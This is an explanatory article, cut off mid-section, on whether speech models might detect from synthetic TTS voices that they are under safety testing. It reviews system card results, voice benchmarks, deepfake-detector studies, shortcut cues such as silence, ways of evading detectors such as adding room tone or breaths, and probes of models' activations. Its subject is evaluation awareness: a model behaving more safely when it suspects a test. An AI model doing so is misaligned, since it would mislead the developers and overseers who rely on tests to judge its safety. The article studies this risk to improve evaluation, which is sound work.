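# Can speech models tell from a synthetic voice that they are being tested?

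## How voice models are tested with synthetic speech, and how that could reveal the test

A speech model is an AI model that takes speech audio directly as input and answers in text or speech. ChatGPT's voice mode runs on one. Research papers also call these models "audio language models" or "spoken language models". Developers test them for safety much as they test text chatbots, by giving them harmful requests and counting how often they refuse. The spoken requests often come from text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into audio. A speech model might be able to distinguish this synthetic speech from recorded human speech. If it also associates synthetic voices with testing, its behaviour in a safety test may not reliably predict how it behaves with users.

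In a typical test, a tester takes a written prompt from an existing collection, such as a request for help with opening a bank account in a stranger's name. TTS software, rather than a person, reads the prompt aloud to produce a clip of perhaps five seconds. The tester plays the clip to the speech model, which answers aloud. Software transcribes the answer, and a classifier marks the transcript as safe or unsafe. The model's score is the share of safe answers over a few hundred prompts.

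Whether a synthetic voice can reveal a test depends on the design of the system. Many voice products are cascades, in which speech recognition software transcribes what the user said and passes only the text to a language model. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) that this step removes accent, emotion and speaking style. The language model therefore receives the same text whether a person or a machine spoke, apart from any "ums" and transcription errors that slip through. It could still recognise a test from the wording.

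A speech model has no such bottleneck. An encoder turns the sound wave into numbers that the language model can process, either as continuous vectors or as discrete tokens from a fixed inventory. Continuous vectors keep more acoustic detail than tokens, according to Aloufi and colleagues. Some products combine the speech-model and cascade designs. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time but can delegate harder reasoning to other models. If it delegates that reasoning through text, the model that receives the text is in the same position as a cascade's language model.

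### What developers have reported

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, gives the clearest early description of the method. OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing text evaluations to audio with Voice Engine, its own TTS system, and fed the audio to GPT-4o. It scored only the words of the output, except when it was testing the sound itself, as in checks for voice cloning. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on "not unsafe" with text prompts and 0.93 with audio prompts. On "not over-refuse", which measures whether the model still answers harmless requests, it scored 0.81 with text and 0.82 with audio.

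OpenAI read these numbers as showing that refusals transfer strongly from text to audio, which seems fair. But the comparison was only between written prompts and synthetic speech, so the small gap doesn't show how GPT-4o would have responded to the same requests spoken by a person.

OpenAI itself raised doubts about the method. It noted that equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and that a wrong answer may be the fault of the TTS system rather than the model. It also questioned whether TTS inputs represent the audio that users provide, since they may miss intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk, which "could lead to different model behavior in practical usage". OpenAI did not raise the possibility that a model might take the synthetic voice as a sign of a test. The company checked GPT-4o across a range of voices, but it produced those with Voice Engine too. Human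 voices were used mainly in red teaming, in which more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried to provoke bad behaviour.

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting safety scores separately for real users' speech and synthetic speech. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) uses one set of prompts taken from recordings that users had agreed to share, and another that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. The scores below are for GPT-Live-1 and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), in the six categories that both sets cover. Higher scores are safer.

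| Category | AVM, user prompts | AVM, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, user prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

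A plain average over the six categories rises from 0.72 to 0.94 on the synthetic prompts and from 0.89 to 0.93 on the user prompts, so most of the improvement is on synthetic speech. In one category, emotional reliance, the score rose on synthetic prompts but fell on user prompts, though OpenAI notes that the drop is not statistically significant. Someone who already suspects that models behave better for synthetic voices could take these results as support.

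It would be weak support. The older model had little room to improve on the user prompts, and it did worse on synthetic speech in every category, the opposite of what we would expect if it behaved better when tested. The two sets also differ in content. OpenAI describes the synthetic prompts as clear, deliberately constructed risks, while the user prompts have longer histories, more ambiguity and people who keep pushing. OpenAI warns that strong results on the synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior", and the differences in content would be enough to explain that.

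OpenAI's description of how it tested the user prompts is also ambiguous: "We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response". GPT-Live may have received the recordings, with the transcripts made for the graders. Or it may have received only the transcripts, in which case the table compares text with synthetic speech and again includes no human speech.

GPT-Live-1.1 has since replaced GPT-Live-1. According to a Russian-language news report, kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new version did worse than its predecessor in four safety areas, including mental health and emotional reliance. The report also mentions tests of whether the model admits its own errors. Recognising a test would matter there, because a model that hides errors only when it thinks it isn't being checked would look honest in the results.

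Other developers have published less about whose voices they use. According to the model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (March 2026), Google DeepMind synthesised audio for every prompt of ComplexFuncBench, a travel-booking capability test originally written as text. For content safety, the card lists evaluation types (automated tests, human evaluations and a review before release) but gives no audio scores or information about voices. For the most severe risks, Google relied on its evaluation of a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

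Google has moved on to newer voice models, and its *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports a score of 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, which measures how reliably voice agents complete tasks. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* also reports gains on two capability benchmarks for GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for software developers. None of these figures shows whether the models refuse a person and a synthetic voice equally often.

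### Test audio in academic benchmarks

Academic researchers describe their audio more explicitly. *VoiceBench*, a benchmark for voice assistants that Chen, Yue and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 6,783 spoken instructions across eight tasks. People recorded the 1,753 instructions for three of the tasks. The rest, about three quarters of the total, came mainly from text-to-speech (TTS) because the researchers found human recording "prohibitively expensive".

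The 520 safety prompts in VoiceBench are in its text-to-speech part. They come from AdvBench, a collection of written requests for harmful content, and average 12 words. GPT-4o rewrote symbols and other unpronounceable text, and Google's text-to-speech service read out the result. A program then searched each written reply for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The human recordings cover general knowledge and reasoning. VoiceBench therefore has no harmful requests in a human voice, so comparing its parts cannot separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the request.

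Chen and colleagues checked whether their choice of TTS system mattered, and found that the voice assistants kept the same ranking across several systems. This is useful for ranking assistants, but the check only compared one kind of synthetic speech with another, so it would miss a cue common to all of them.

Aloufi and colleagues used the same neutral female voice with an American accent throughout their safety set, which has 14 categories of unsafe request with 100 prompts each, so that any difference between categories would reflect the content of the request. They argue that natural recordings mix together the speaker's identity, accent, emotion and recording conditions, and that no existing collection of real speech combines good audio, precise labels for harmful content and a balanced range of speakers. TTS also makes it easier to produce large test sets. Their fairness set has 700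 prompts in 48 vocal variants each, for a total of 33,600 clips. Recording those with actors, including three intensities of anger and sadness, would be a large undertaking. With TTS the researchers can also regenerate the whole set when they change a prompt.

TTS also lets developers test situations that rarely turn up in recordings, which is the reason OpenAI gives for the synthetic half of its GPT-Live tests. By using it, developers avoid the permission checks and removal of personal details that real users' recordings require.

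Some researchers treat the reliance on TTS as a defect. Ivry and Watanabe, in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether speech models can spot an unsafe turn in a spoken conversation, and their conference slides list "synthetic dialogues and TTS" under strong limitations. For *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues at Scale AI recorded people instead. They write that existing benchmarks rely primarily on synthetic speech and that running a text dataset through TTS is not enough, because written prompts lack the hesitations, self-corrections and interruptions of spontaneous speech. Their 452 conversations come from 47 speakers who had a goal but no script, and in one of them a speaker asking about a video game breaks off to talk to a cat.

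Even this benchmark used TTS in its development. Gosai and colleagues first had language models search for weaknesses in speech models through a TTS voice, then gave the successful strategies to human contributors as loose guidance. The benchmark covers memory, consistency and instruction following, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it does not close the gap in safety testing.

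### Four links from a synthetic voice to changed behaviour

For a synthetic voice to distort a safety test in the way the hypothesis supposes, four things have to hold:

1. Trace: the audio signal contains something that separates synthetic speech from human speech.
2. Registration: the speech model picks up that difference in its internal processing.
3. Association: the model connects synthetic speech with being tested.
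4. Action: the model behaves differently because of that connection.

Synthetic speech probably contains traces of its origin. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), people who compared real recordings with cloned versions of the same text noticed that the clones had a steady speaking rate and lacked background sounds, breathing and microphone noise. Some traces are deliberate. According to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), since 31 July 2026 supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark that verification software can detect. But a speech model's encoder mainly extracts the words, so it may discard traces that a person or a purpose-built detector would find.

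Saying that a model associates synthetic voices with testing is a much stronger claim than saying that it registers a voice as synthetic. A model could represent a voice as synthetic in the same way that it represents a voice as elderly or Scottish, and draw no conclusion about why someone is talking to it. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell that an interaction is a test and not ordinary use. A model might recognise a test and still refuse requests exactly as often as it otherwise would. Most research on evaluation awareness concerns text models, which can recognise a test from the words or the setting. Spoken tests contain these cues too. A twelve-word request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test prompt in any voice, so a synthetic voice matters only for the evidence it adds.

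To isolate that addition, researchers need a matched comparison, in which they give a model the same words in human and synthetic speech and compare its responses. Studies of the earlier links use other measures. For anti-spoofing detectors, which are classifiers trained to separate synthetic, converted or replayed speech from human speech, researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER). A detector scores each clip, and clips on one side of a threshold count as synthetic. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of synthetic clips as it wrongly flags of human clips. An EER of zero is perfect, and 50% is chance.

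AUROC, another common measure, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If synthetic speech is the positive class, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the synthetic clip scores higher in nine out of ten random pairs of one synthetic and one human clip. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main tool for studying registration is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's internal activations to see whether they carry a given piece of information. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it.

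Speech models respond differently to audio that is unlike their training data, which could explain a different response to synthetic speech more simply than the model recognizing a test. Chen and colleagues found that new accents, noisy surroundings and mispronunciations all hurt the performance of voice assistants, and that speech models suffered more than cascades did. Clean TTS audio could also be unfamiliar, or human speech could be, if a model was trained largely on TTS. So a matched comparison that found more refusals for synthetic speech would show that the voice matters, but not why.

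The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is reacting to unfamiliar audio, its answers to harmless questions should change too, and an odd human recording, such as one from a bad phone line, should have similar effects. The errors could go in either direction, because a model that misunderstands a request may refuse it needlessly or answer it when it shouldn't. If the model is instead acting on a suspicion that it is being tested, the change should appear mainly in the behaviour that testers check, and should be towards whatever the model has learned that testers reward. This second pattern is worrying because it would make the model look safer than it is.

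As of autumn 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether speech models can tell from a synthetic voice that they are being tested. The closest is a check in *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether speech models give in to a user's wrong opinions. To rule out TTS artefacts, *Hearing is Believing?* put the same maths questions to two models in a TTS voice and in three human voices, and got similar results. It did not examine whether either model connected the voice with a test.

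## Detector studies: what separates synthetic speech from human speech

Of the four links, the trace in the signal has the most research behind it, because banks, call centres and phone companies want to catch cloned voices. Some classifiers detect synthetic speech reliably on some audio. In autumn 2026, the best commercial detectors made only a few errors in thousands of clips, while several well-known open detectors did about as well as chance on the same clips.

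Human listeners are much worse than the best software at detecting synthetic speech. In *The State Of TTS* (2025), Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues asked native speakers of American English whether clips came from a person or a machine. Listeners judged cloned voices from the commercial providers ElevenLabs and PlayHT to be human about 70% of the time, about as often as they did recordings of real people. They judged the best open-source system to be human 50% of the time.

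### How text becomes sound, and what each stage leaves behind

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the usual three stages of a text-to-speech (TTS) system. Text analysis converts the characters into phonemes, the sound units of a language, or similar features. An acoustic model turns these into a frame-by-frame description of how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. A vocoder then generates the waveform.

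Newer systems merge or replace some of these stages. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes Maya1 as a language model that predicts the codes of a neural audio codec, a learned compression system whose decoder turns codes back into sound. Maya1 predicts seven codes per frame: one for rhythm and pacing, two for phonetic detail and four for fine spectral detail. MeloTTS uses a single network for both the acoustic model and waveform generation.

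The early stages of speech synthesis set timing and melody. Human pauses vary with the sentence, the speaker and the style, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this variation is hard to predict from text analysis. This can produce the steady pace that listeners noticed in *Beyond the Benchmark*. Flat intonation is another sign of synthetic speech. When Varadhan and colleagues asked 15 raters what made a voice sound synthetic, they cited unnatural pauses for 23% of open-source clips and flat delivery for 21%. For commercial clips the figures were 7% and 5%, close to the 4% and 2% for real people. A modern test voice probably won't sound robotic, as it might have a few years ago.

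The vocoder or codec decoder leaves traces in the spectrum. Codec-based systems introduce rounding errors because they have only a limited set of codes to choose from. According to Singh and colleagues, the layers that build up MeloTTS's waveform tend to add periodic artefacts at high frequencies. However, Singh and colleagues did not measure either of these signatures, and they write that the signatures of modern systems are poorly understood. Older TTS systems that joined recorded fragments left more visible traces. Zhang and colleagues found bursts across all frequencies where the joins probably were.

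Synthetic and human speech also differ in the sound between words. A recording of a person picks up breaths, swallowing, lip contact, microphone hiss and the sound of the room. A TTS system has no room or microphone, and its acoustic model usually fills a pause with either silence or sound that closely follows its training data. Zhang and colleagues examined spectrograms and found that the pauses from one family of TTS systems lacked the faint white noise in the human recordings. Voice conversion, which changes the speaker of an existing recording, kept the breathing but lost the lip sounds.

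Some of these traces are easy to hide. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that replaces digital silence (samples that are all exactly zero) with recorded room tone. Other attackers add lip smacks and in-breaths to finished synthetic speech. Both tricks work against detectors that depend too much on one cue.

### Traces of how a dataset was assembled

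A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data, whether or not it has anything to do with synthesis. For example, if the human clips have a lower sampling rate than the synthetic ones, they lack the highest frequencies, and a detector can learn to tell the classes apart by that difference. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

The best-documented shortcut is silence in the data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that supply labelled speech for training and testing anti-spoofing detectors. In the 2019 edition, human recordings tend to have much longer silences at the start and end than synthetic clips. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of each clip's opening silence. It reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1%, where chance is 50%.

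They then trimmed the silence, and the EER of RawNet2, a standard detector at the time, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. The EER of another detector, which they trained on the original clips and tested on trimmed ones, rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Much of these detectors' apparent skill therefore came from silence, but 15.5% is still far better than chance, so the speech itself must have contained some cues too.

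The silence differs because developers usually trim it from TTS training data, so the systems learn to produce none at the ends of a clip. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, about 40% of each human recording was silent, and markedly less for most TTS systems. However, one TTS system in the 2019 data and one in a separate Chinese-built dataset had about as much silence as people did.

In other datasets, however, fake clips have more silence than real ones. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that the fakes in FakeAVCeleb, a collection of manipulated videos, begin with silence that the real clips lack. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) reports extra silence at the end of fake clips in the part of ASVspoof that covers replayed recordings. A detector that relied on silence length in one of these datasets would fail in another. Müller and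 colleagues therefore distinguish the length of a silence from its content. They consider the content a legitimate cue because a TTS system is unlikely to imitate background noise and microphone artefacts perfectly.

The ASVspoof organisers responded by including hidden test subsets with no non-speech in the 2021 edition. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts that the top-ranked systems did worse on these subsets, with a larger drop for TTS than for voice conversion. The problem persists in newer detectors. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) separately altered the non-speech parts, spectrum and energy of clips to see which changes affected a detector with a large modern encoder. The non-speech changes had the largest effect.

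Loudness and filtering can also mislead detectors. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) built a detector on an audio language model and tested how it responded to changes unrelated to synthesis. Adding half a second of digital silence made the detector classify 12.4% of genuine ASVspoof 5 clips as synthetic, and turning up the volume until the sound clipped did the same for 15.6%. When they applied similar processing to both genuine and synthetic clips during training, these error rates fell to 4.0% and 8.4%.

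Shortcuts are a problem for people who build detectors, but they could also help a speech model recognize a safety test. If test clips always start without a pause, stay at constant loudness and have no room noise, while users' audio never has these features, a model could separate the two without detecting anything about the synthesis. It would be relying on how the files were prepared. A tester could remove some of these cues by matching the recording channel, but a better TTS engine would not remove them.

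### How a detector works

Most current detectors combine a large pretrained encoder with a small classifier. A clip goes through the following steps:

1. The detector takes a few seconds of the waveform and passes it to a self-supervised encoder, a network that has learned the structure of speech from unlabelled audio. A common choice is XLS-R, which learned from 436,000 hours in many languages.
2. The encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors at each of its layers. Some detectors use only the last layer, while others learn a weighted mix, because the lower layers keep more acoustic detail and the higher ones more abstract patterns.
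3. A classification head condenses the vectors into one score. In a widely used head called AASIST, regions of time and frequency form the nodes of a graph, and the head learns which of them matter for the decision.
4. The detector compares the score with a threshold and labels the clip as human or synthetic.

Developers train the detector on many clips correctly labeled as human or synthetic, adjusting the head, and often the encoder too, to widen the gap between the two classes' scores.

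A low equal error rate (EER) doesn't guarantee that a detector will be accurate in use. Researchers choose the EER threshold after the test, using the labels, but a detector in use needs a threshold before the audio arrives. One version of Xiao and Dang's detector separated real from synthetic speech with an EER below 2% in each of seven languages. But with a single threshold for all the test data, it labelled 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings as synthetic. The new recordings had shifted its scores, although the scores for real and synthetic speech were still well separated.

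### ASVspoof 5 and the best error rates

ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, makes memorising much harder. The organisers call each synthesis or conversion method an "attack". According to *Spooftral* (Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026), the training set has eight TTS attacks, the development set has eight different ones, and the evaluation set has 16 that appear in neither. Some of these 16 are adversarial, meaning a filter has altered the synthetic speech to defeat a detector or a speaker-verification system. The speakers also differ between the sets (*ASVspoof 5*, 2024).

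The organisers also ran both human and synthetic speech through codecs, including a neural one. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) notes that the codecs vary in bitrate and sampling rate to imitate transmission and storage. A neural codec leaves similar marks whether it compresses a real voice or decodes a synthetic one, so a detector that treats every codec artefact as a sign of synthesis will flag real speech as synthetic.

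Even with this design, a detector could learn who the real speakers in the training set are, although this would not help it with the new speakers in the evaluation set. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) reports that when the training clips were sorted into 32 clusters by how the speakers sound, the human clips fell into a few clusters, and most of the others contained only synthetic speech.

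In the 2024 challenge, the best entry allowed to use additional training data had an EER of 2.59%. Commercial systems have since achieved lower EERs. The table shows EERs in percent on five test sets, plus a pooled EER that uses one threshold across all 14 sets of the leaderboard that *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The numbers come from Xiao and Dang, who took the leaderboard as it stood on 31 October 2026 and added results for their own VeriSpoof-Plus and the figures that Teffic-Audio's developers published in *Teffic-Audio* (2026).

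| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 (telephone codecs) | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | Codecfake | Pooled, 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulate VELMA-2 (proprietary) | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Teffic-Audio (proprietary) | 0.24 | 2.04 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| Hiya Authenticity (proprietary) | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 5.73 | 2.32 |
| VeriSpoof-Plus (open) | 0.22 | 3.44 | 3.40 | 1.90 | 0.12 | 2.14 |
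| DF-Arena-1B (open) | 1.14 | 4.66 | 17.25 | 0.91 | 8.37 | 9.52 |
| Nes2Net-X (open) | 0.12 | 2.17 | 22.06 | 7.75 | 39.34 | 17.37 |
| AASIST (open) | 0.83 | 11.46 | 35.53 | 43.01 | 51.06 | 32.77 |

All seven detectors perform very well on ASVspoof 2019, and Nes2Net-X performs best. On Codecfake, which contains speech from neural codecs, Nes2Net-X gets almost 40% wrong, and AASIST is no better than guessing.

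The low error rates of the top detectors show that a wide range of synthetic speech still carries a detectable trace. It is harder to judge how well these results would carry over to new audio, because the companies do not disclose their training data. Detectors certainly do better on data similar to what they were trained on. When Xiao and Dang added Codecfake's training set to their own detector's training data, its EER on the Codecfake test set fell from 4.97% to 0.12%. Its EER on ASVspoof 5 rose from 2.59% to 3.40%, because ASVspoof 5 now made up a smaller share of the training data.

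Neural Defend, a company that sells detectors, claims an even lower EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, based on its own evaluation.

### New engines, real-world recordings and phone lines

In January 2026 Singh and colleagues tested what happens with TTS systems that the usual benchmarks lack. They took 4,000 lines from a collection of everyday written dialogues and had Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS speak each of them. Dia2 generates dialogue as a stream and keeps earlier turns in memory, so its voice doesn't reset with every sentence. They then ran three open detectors on the 12,000 clips. Two use XLS-R as the encoder. The third uses the smallest English version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, whose larger versions serve as the encoder in many speech models. The EERs, in percent, were:

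| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-MesoNet | 27.2 | 36.0 | 17.1 |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.1 | 17.6 | 27.1 |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.2 | 19.6 | 23.3 |

None of the detectors was best on all three speech synthesis systems. The Whisper-based detector did best on MeloTTS, which the other two detected least well. Even the better results can come with many false alarms. When XLS-R-SLS is set to miss only 1% of the MeloTTS clips, it wrongly labels 85% of the human speech as synthetic.

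Singh and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how the TTS systems work, which is plausible, but three systems and three detectors can't establish it. They also don't identify the human recordings they used for comparison, so some of the errors may come from those. They all work for UncovAI, which sells its own detector, and they report "near-perfect" results for it. They give only F1 scores for that detector, which combine missed fakes and false alarms at one threshold, so its results aren't directly comparable with the EERs above.

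A larger and newer comparison, run by the audio company Podonos, had similar results. Its leaderboard uses 4,524 English clips, half of them human and half from about 25 TTS and voice-cloning systems. The clips average 4.8 seconds, about as long as a spoken safety prompt. Podonos keeps the labels private and scores each detector at its normal threshold. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the results of 29 October 2026. Two Neural Defend models made three errors each, an accuracy of 99.93%, and several competitors scored above 99%. Of the 11 detectors that anyone can download, nine scored between 48% and 63%, and one of those labelled every clip as fake.

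The commercial results varied widely too. Hive missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the human ones as synthetic. Podonos does not report EERs, so a detector with a bad score may still separate the classes but have a badly set threshold.

The top scores should be treated with caution. Selvarajan and colleagues work for the winning company, which ran its own models and submitted the predictions, as most companies on the leaderboard now do. More fundamentally, all the human speech comes from three public collections of people reading aloud, which detector developers have had for years. A detector might do well partly because it has learned what those collections sound like. The scores also don't show how well it would handle someone talking to a phone in a noisy kitchen.

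Detectors lose accuracy on audio from outside the laboratory. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes that circulated in 2024, includes recordings from social media in dozens of languages. Selvarajan and colleagues cite its finding that the AUROC of open audio detectors dropped by about half compared with earlier benchmarks, which would leave a nearly perfect detector close to chance. The table shows better results on In-the-Wild, where several current systems have EERs below 2%, but that dataset has been public since 2022 and developers know it well.

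The effect of a phone line is easier to isolate, because ASVspoof 2021 reuses synthesis methods from 2019 and sends the speech through telephone codecs. Every detector in the table has a higher EER on the 2021 set, from about three times as high for Hiya to about 18 times for Nes2Net-X, though the best systems still have error rates of 1 to 2%. Noise and reverberation raise error rates more. VeriSpoof-Plus made no errors on a sample from LibriSeVoc, a set of clean audiobook speech and synthetic versions of it, but had an EER of 7.7% after Xiao and Dang added noise, reverberation and codecs.

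Podonos has also prepared telephone versions of its clips. One set keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, as on an old landline, which would remove any high-frequency artefacts like those Singh and colleagues describe. No results were available at the end of October 2026.

The clean condition is probably the most relevant one for safety tests. Testers usually feed TTS files straight into the model, with no phone line or room in between, so the traces of synthesis reach it intact. If users' speech arrives through microphones and compression, the test audio also differs from it in channel.

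### Watermarks

Unlike the accidental traces described so far, a watermark is added deliberately. The provider changes the waveform slightly, in a pattern that people can't hear but matching software can find. OpenAI, for example, uses SynthID in GPT-Live. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a machine-readable format, and the Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The rule also covers other kinds of marking, such as recording a file's origin in its metadata, but a speech model that receives only the waveform would not get that information.

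If more TTS providers add watermarks, test audio could carry a consistent mark however natural the voice becomes. Nobody appears to have tested whether speech models detect such marks. They might not, because unlike watermark detectors, they aren't given the pattern to look for. But neural networks can pick up very faint regularities if these help with their training task. A simple first test would be to check whether a linear probe on a model's activations can separate TTS clips with the watermark from the same clips without it.

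### From detectors to speech models

The detector studies support the first link of the hypothesis. Synthetic speech from most current systems contains traces that a purpose-built classifier can find, at least in clean audio and if its training has kept up with the synthesis methods. Older detectors do poorly on new voices, but better-trained detectors find traces in the same clips, so the traces haven't disappeared.

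Detector studies don't show whether conversational speech models can tell synthetic speech from human speech. A detector is trained for this one task on labelled examples; the ASVspoof 5 training set has 163,560 synthetic clips and 18,797 human ones. A conversational speech model usually has no such training. Weizman and colleagues found that in one conversational model, Voxtral, the difference between human and synthetic speech was harder to recover after the language-model layers than before them.

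## Studies of speech models themselves: direct questions and internal probes

Speech models learn mainly to transcribe, translate and answer, but they may also learn to distinguish human from synthetic speech. Researchers have looked for signs of this by asking a model whether the voice in a clip is real, and by checking whether its internal activations differ between human and synthetic clips.

When asked whether a voice is human or synthetic, the open speech models of 2023 to 2025 do about as well as guessing. Most newer models also rate synthetic voices as human, although some of Google's Gemini models do better. But a simple classifier can tell synthetic voices from human ones quite well using the activations of Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

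### Asking open models

Gu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ALLM4ADD*, asked four versions of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio whether speech clips were real or fake. These open speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba join a Whisper encoder to a language model. The researchers played each model the evaluation clips of ASVspoof 2019 and tried five wordings, such as "Is this audio fake or real? Answer fake or real." Rules sorted the replies into "real" and "fake", and GPT-3.5 judged those the rules couldn't sort. Replies that gave no verdict counted as wrong.

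Averaged over the five wordings, the models were right about 10% to 14% of the time. These low scores mostly reflect the mix of clips. Only 7,355 of the 71,237 clips are human speech, so a model that always answers "real" scores 10.32%. Qwen-Audio-Chat did this with every wording and got exactly that score. A model that always answered "fake" would have scored almost 90%, also without hearing any difference between human and synthetic speech.

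*Investigating the Viability of Employing Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Chuchra, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the conversational version of Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, a model with a second encoder for general audio. The test used equal numbers of human and synthetic clips from the same dataset, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Across three prompts, Qwen2-Audio scored between 34% and 43% and SALMONN between 45% and 50%. With a plain question, Qwen2-Audio scored 34% and SALMONN 46%. With a prompt that described common features of synthetic speech, including a monotonous tone, a robotic texture and clicks, Qwen2-Audio scored 43% and SALMONN 45%.

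Scores well below 50% seem more likely to come from the scoring method than from a model that hears a difference and reliably gets the answer backwards. Chuchra and colleagues left out replies in the wrong format, so the clips they did score may no longer have been balanced.

*Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also reports AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of real and fake clips. On ASVspoof 2019, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a later Alibaba model, scored 0.59 and the 7-billion-parameter version 0.52, both close to chance (0.5). The larger version answered correctly for only 1.28% of clips. Always answering "real" would have been correct for about 10%, so many of the model's replies were probably unusable.

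The models did much better after a little fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, in this case clips paired with the correct answer. The two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni then classified 98.76% and 96.07% of the ASVspoof 2019 clips correctly. SALMONN reached 98% on the balanced set after Chuchra and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 5,160 clips.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the acoustic evidence reaches the model, but that the model has trouble accessing it because its earlier training favoured the meaning of speech. If the pretrained audio encoder was unaltered, as they report, it must already have been passing on whatever information the fine-tuned model used.

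It's less clear that the fine-tuned models used traces of synthesis in general. When Chuchra and colleagues moved a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio from ASVspoof 2019 to In-the-Wild, its accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Synthetic clips make up 37% of In-the-Wild, so the model was apparently labeling nearly every clip fake. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni still had 93% accuracy on the telephone recordings of ASVspoof 2021, but about 90% of those are synthetic, and its AUROC was only 0.69. The models had probably learned some cues that were specific to ASVspoof 2019, such as silences that give away its synthetic clips, or too faint to survive a phone line.

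Guo and colleagues also tried to make the acoustic evidence more accessible by giving the model a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's energy is spread over time and frequency, along with the audio. The model processed the spectrogram with its vision encoder. Accuracy rose from 98.76% to 99.46% on ASVspoof 2019, but only from 93.04% to 93.05% on the 2021 recordings, so poor access to the evidence can't be the whole problem.

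### Newer and larger models

Most of the models above are small and a few generations old. *HoliAntiSpoof* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model, Gemini-3-Flash, by asking it to judge clips from several datasets. Its accuracy was 63.39% on a mixed set and 60.73% on SpoofCeleb, which the paper describes as close to chance. On HAD, which consists mostly of recordings with faked passages, it scored 78.59%. So it wasn't answering "real" every time, as Qwen-Audio-Chat did, although a tendency to answer "fake" would be enough to do well on HAD.

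For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained both the audio encoder and the language model of Qwen2.5-Omni on a large collection of labelled clips. The model scored 96.16% on the mixed set and 90.36% on SpoofCeleb. When they added a second encoder specialised in detecting synthetic speech, the scores rose to 98.36% and 94.82%. Even after training, the standard encoder therefore seems to miss some of the traces that the specialised one detects.

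*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of speech models, fifteen in all: six Gemini models, three from OpenAI and six open ones. The models rated 41 human and 160 synthetic clips from 1 to 5 for how human each sounded. The researchers work for Hume AI, which sells voice products, but none of Hume's own models were tested on this task.

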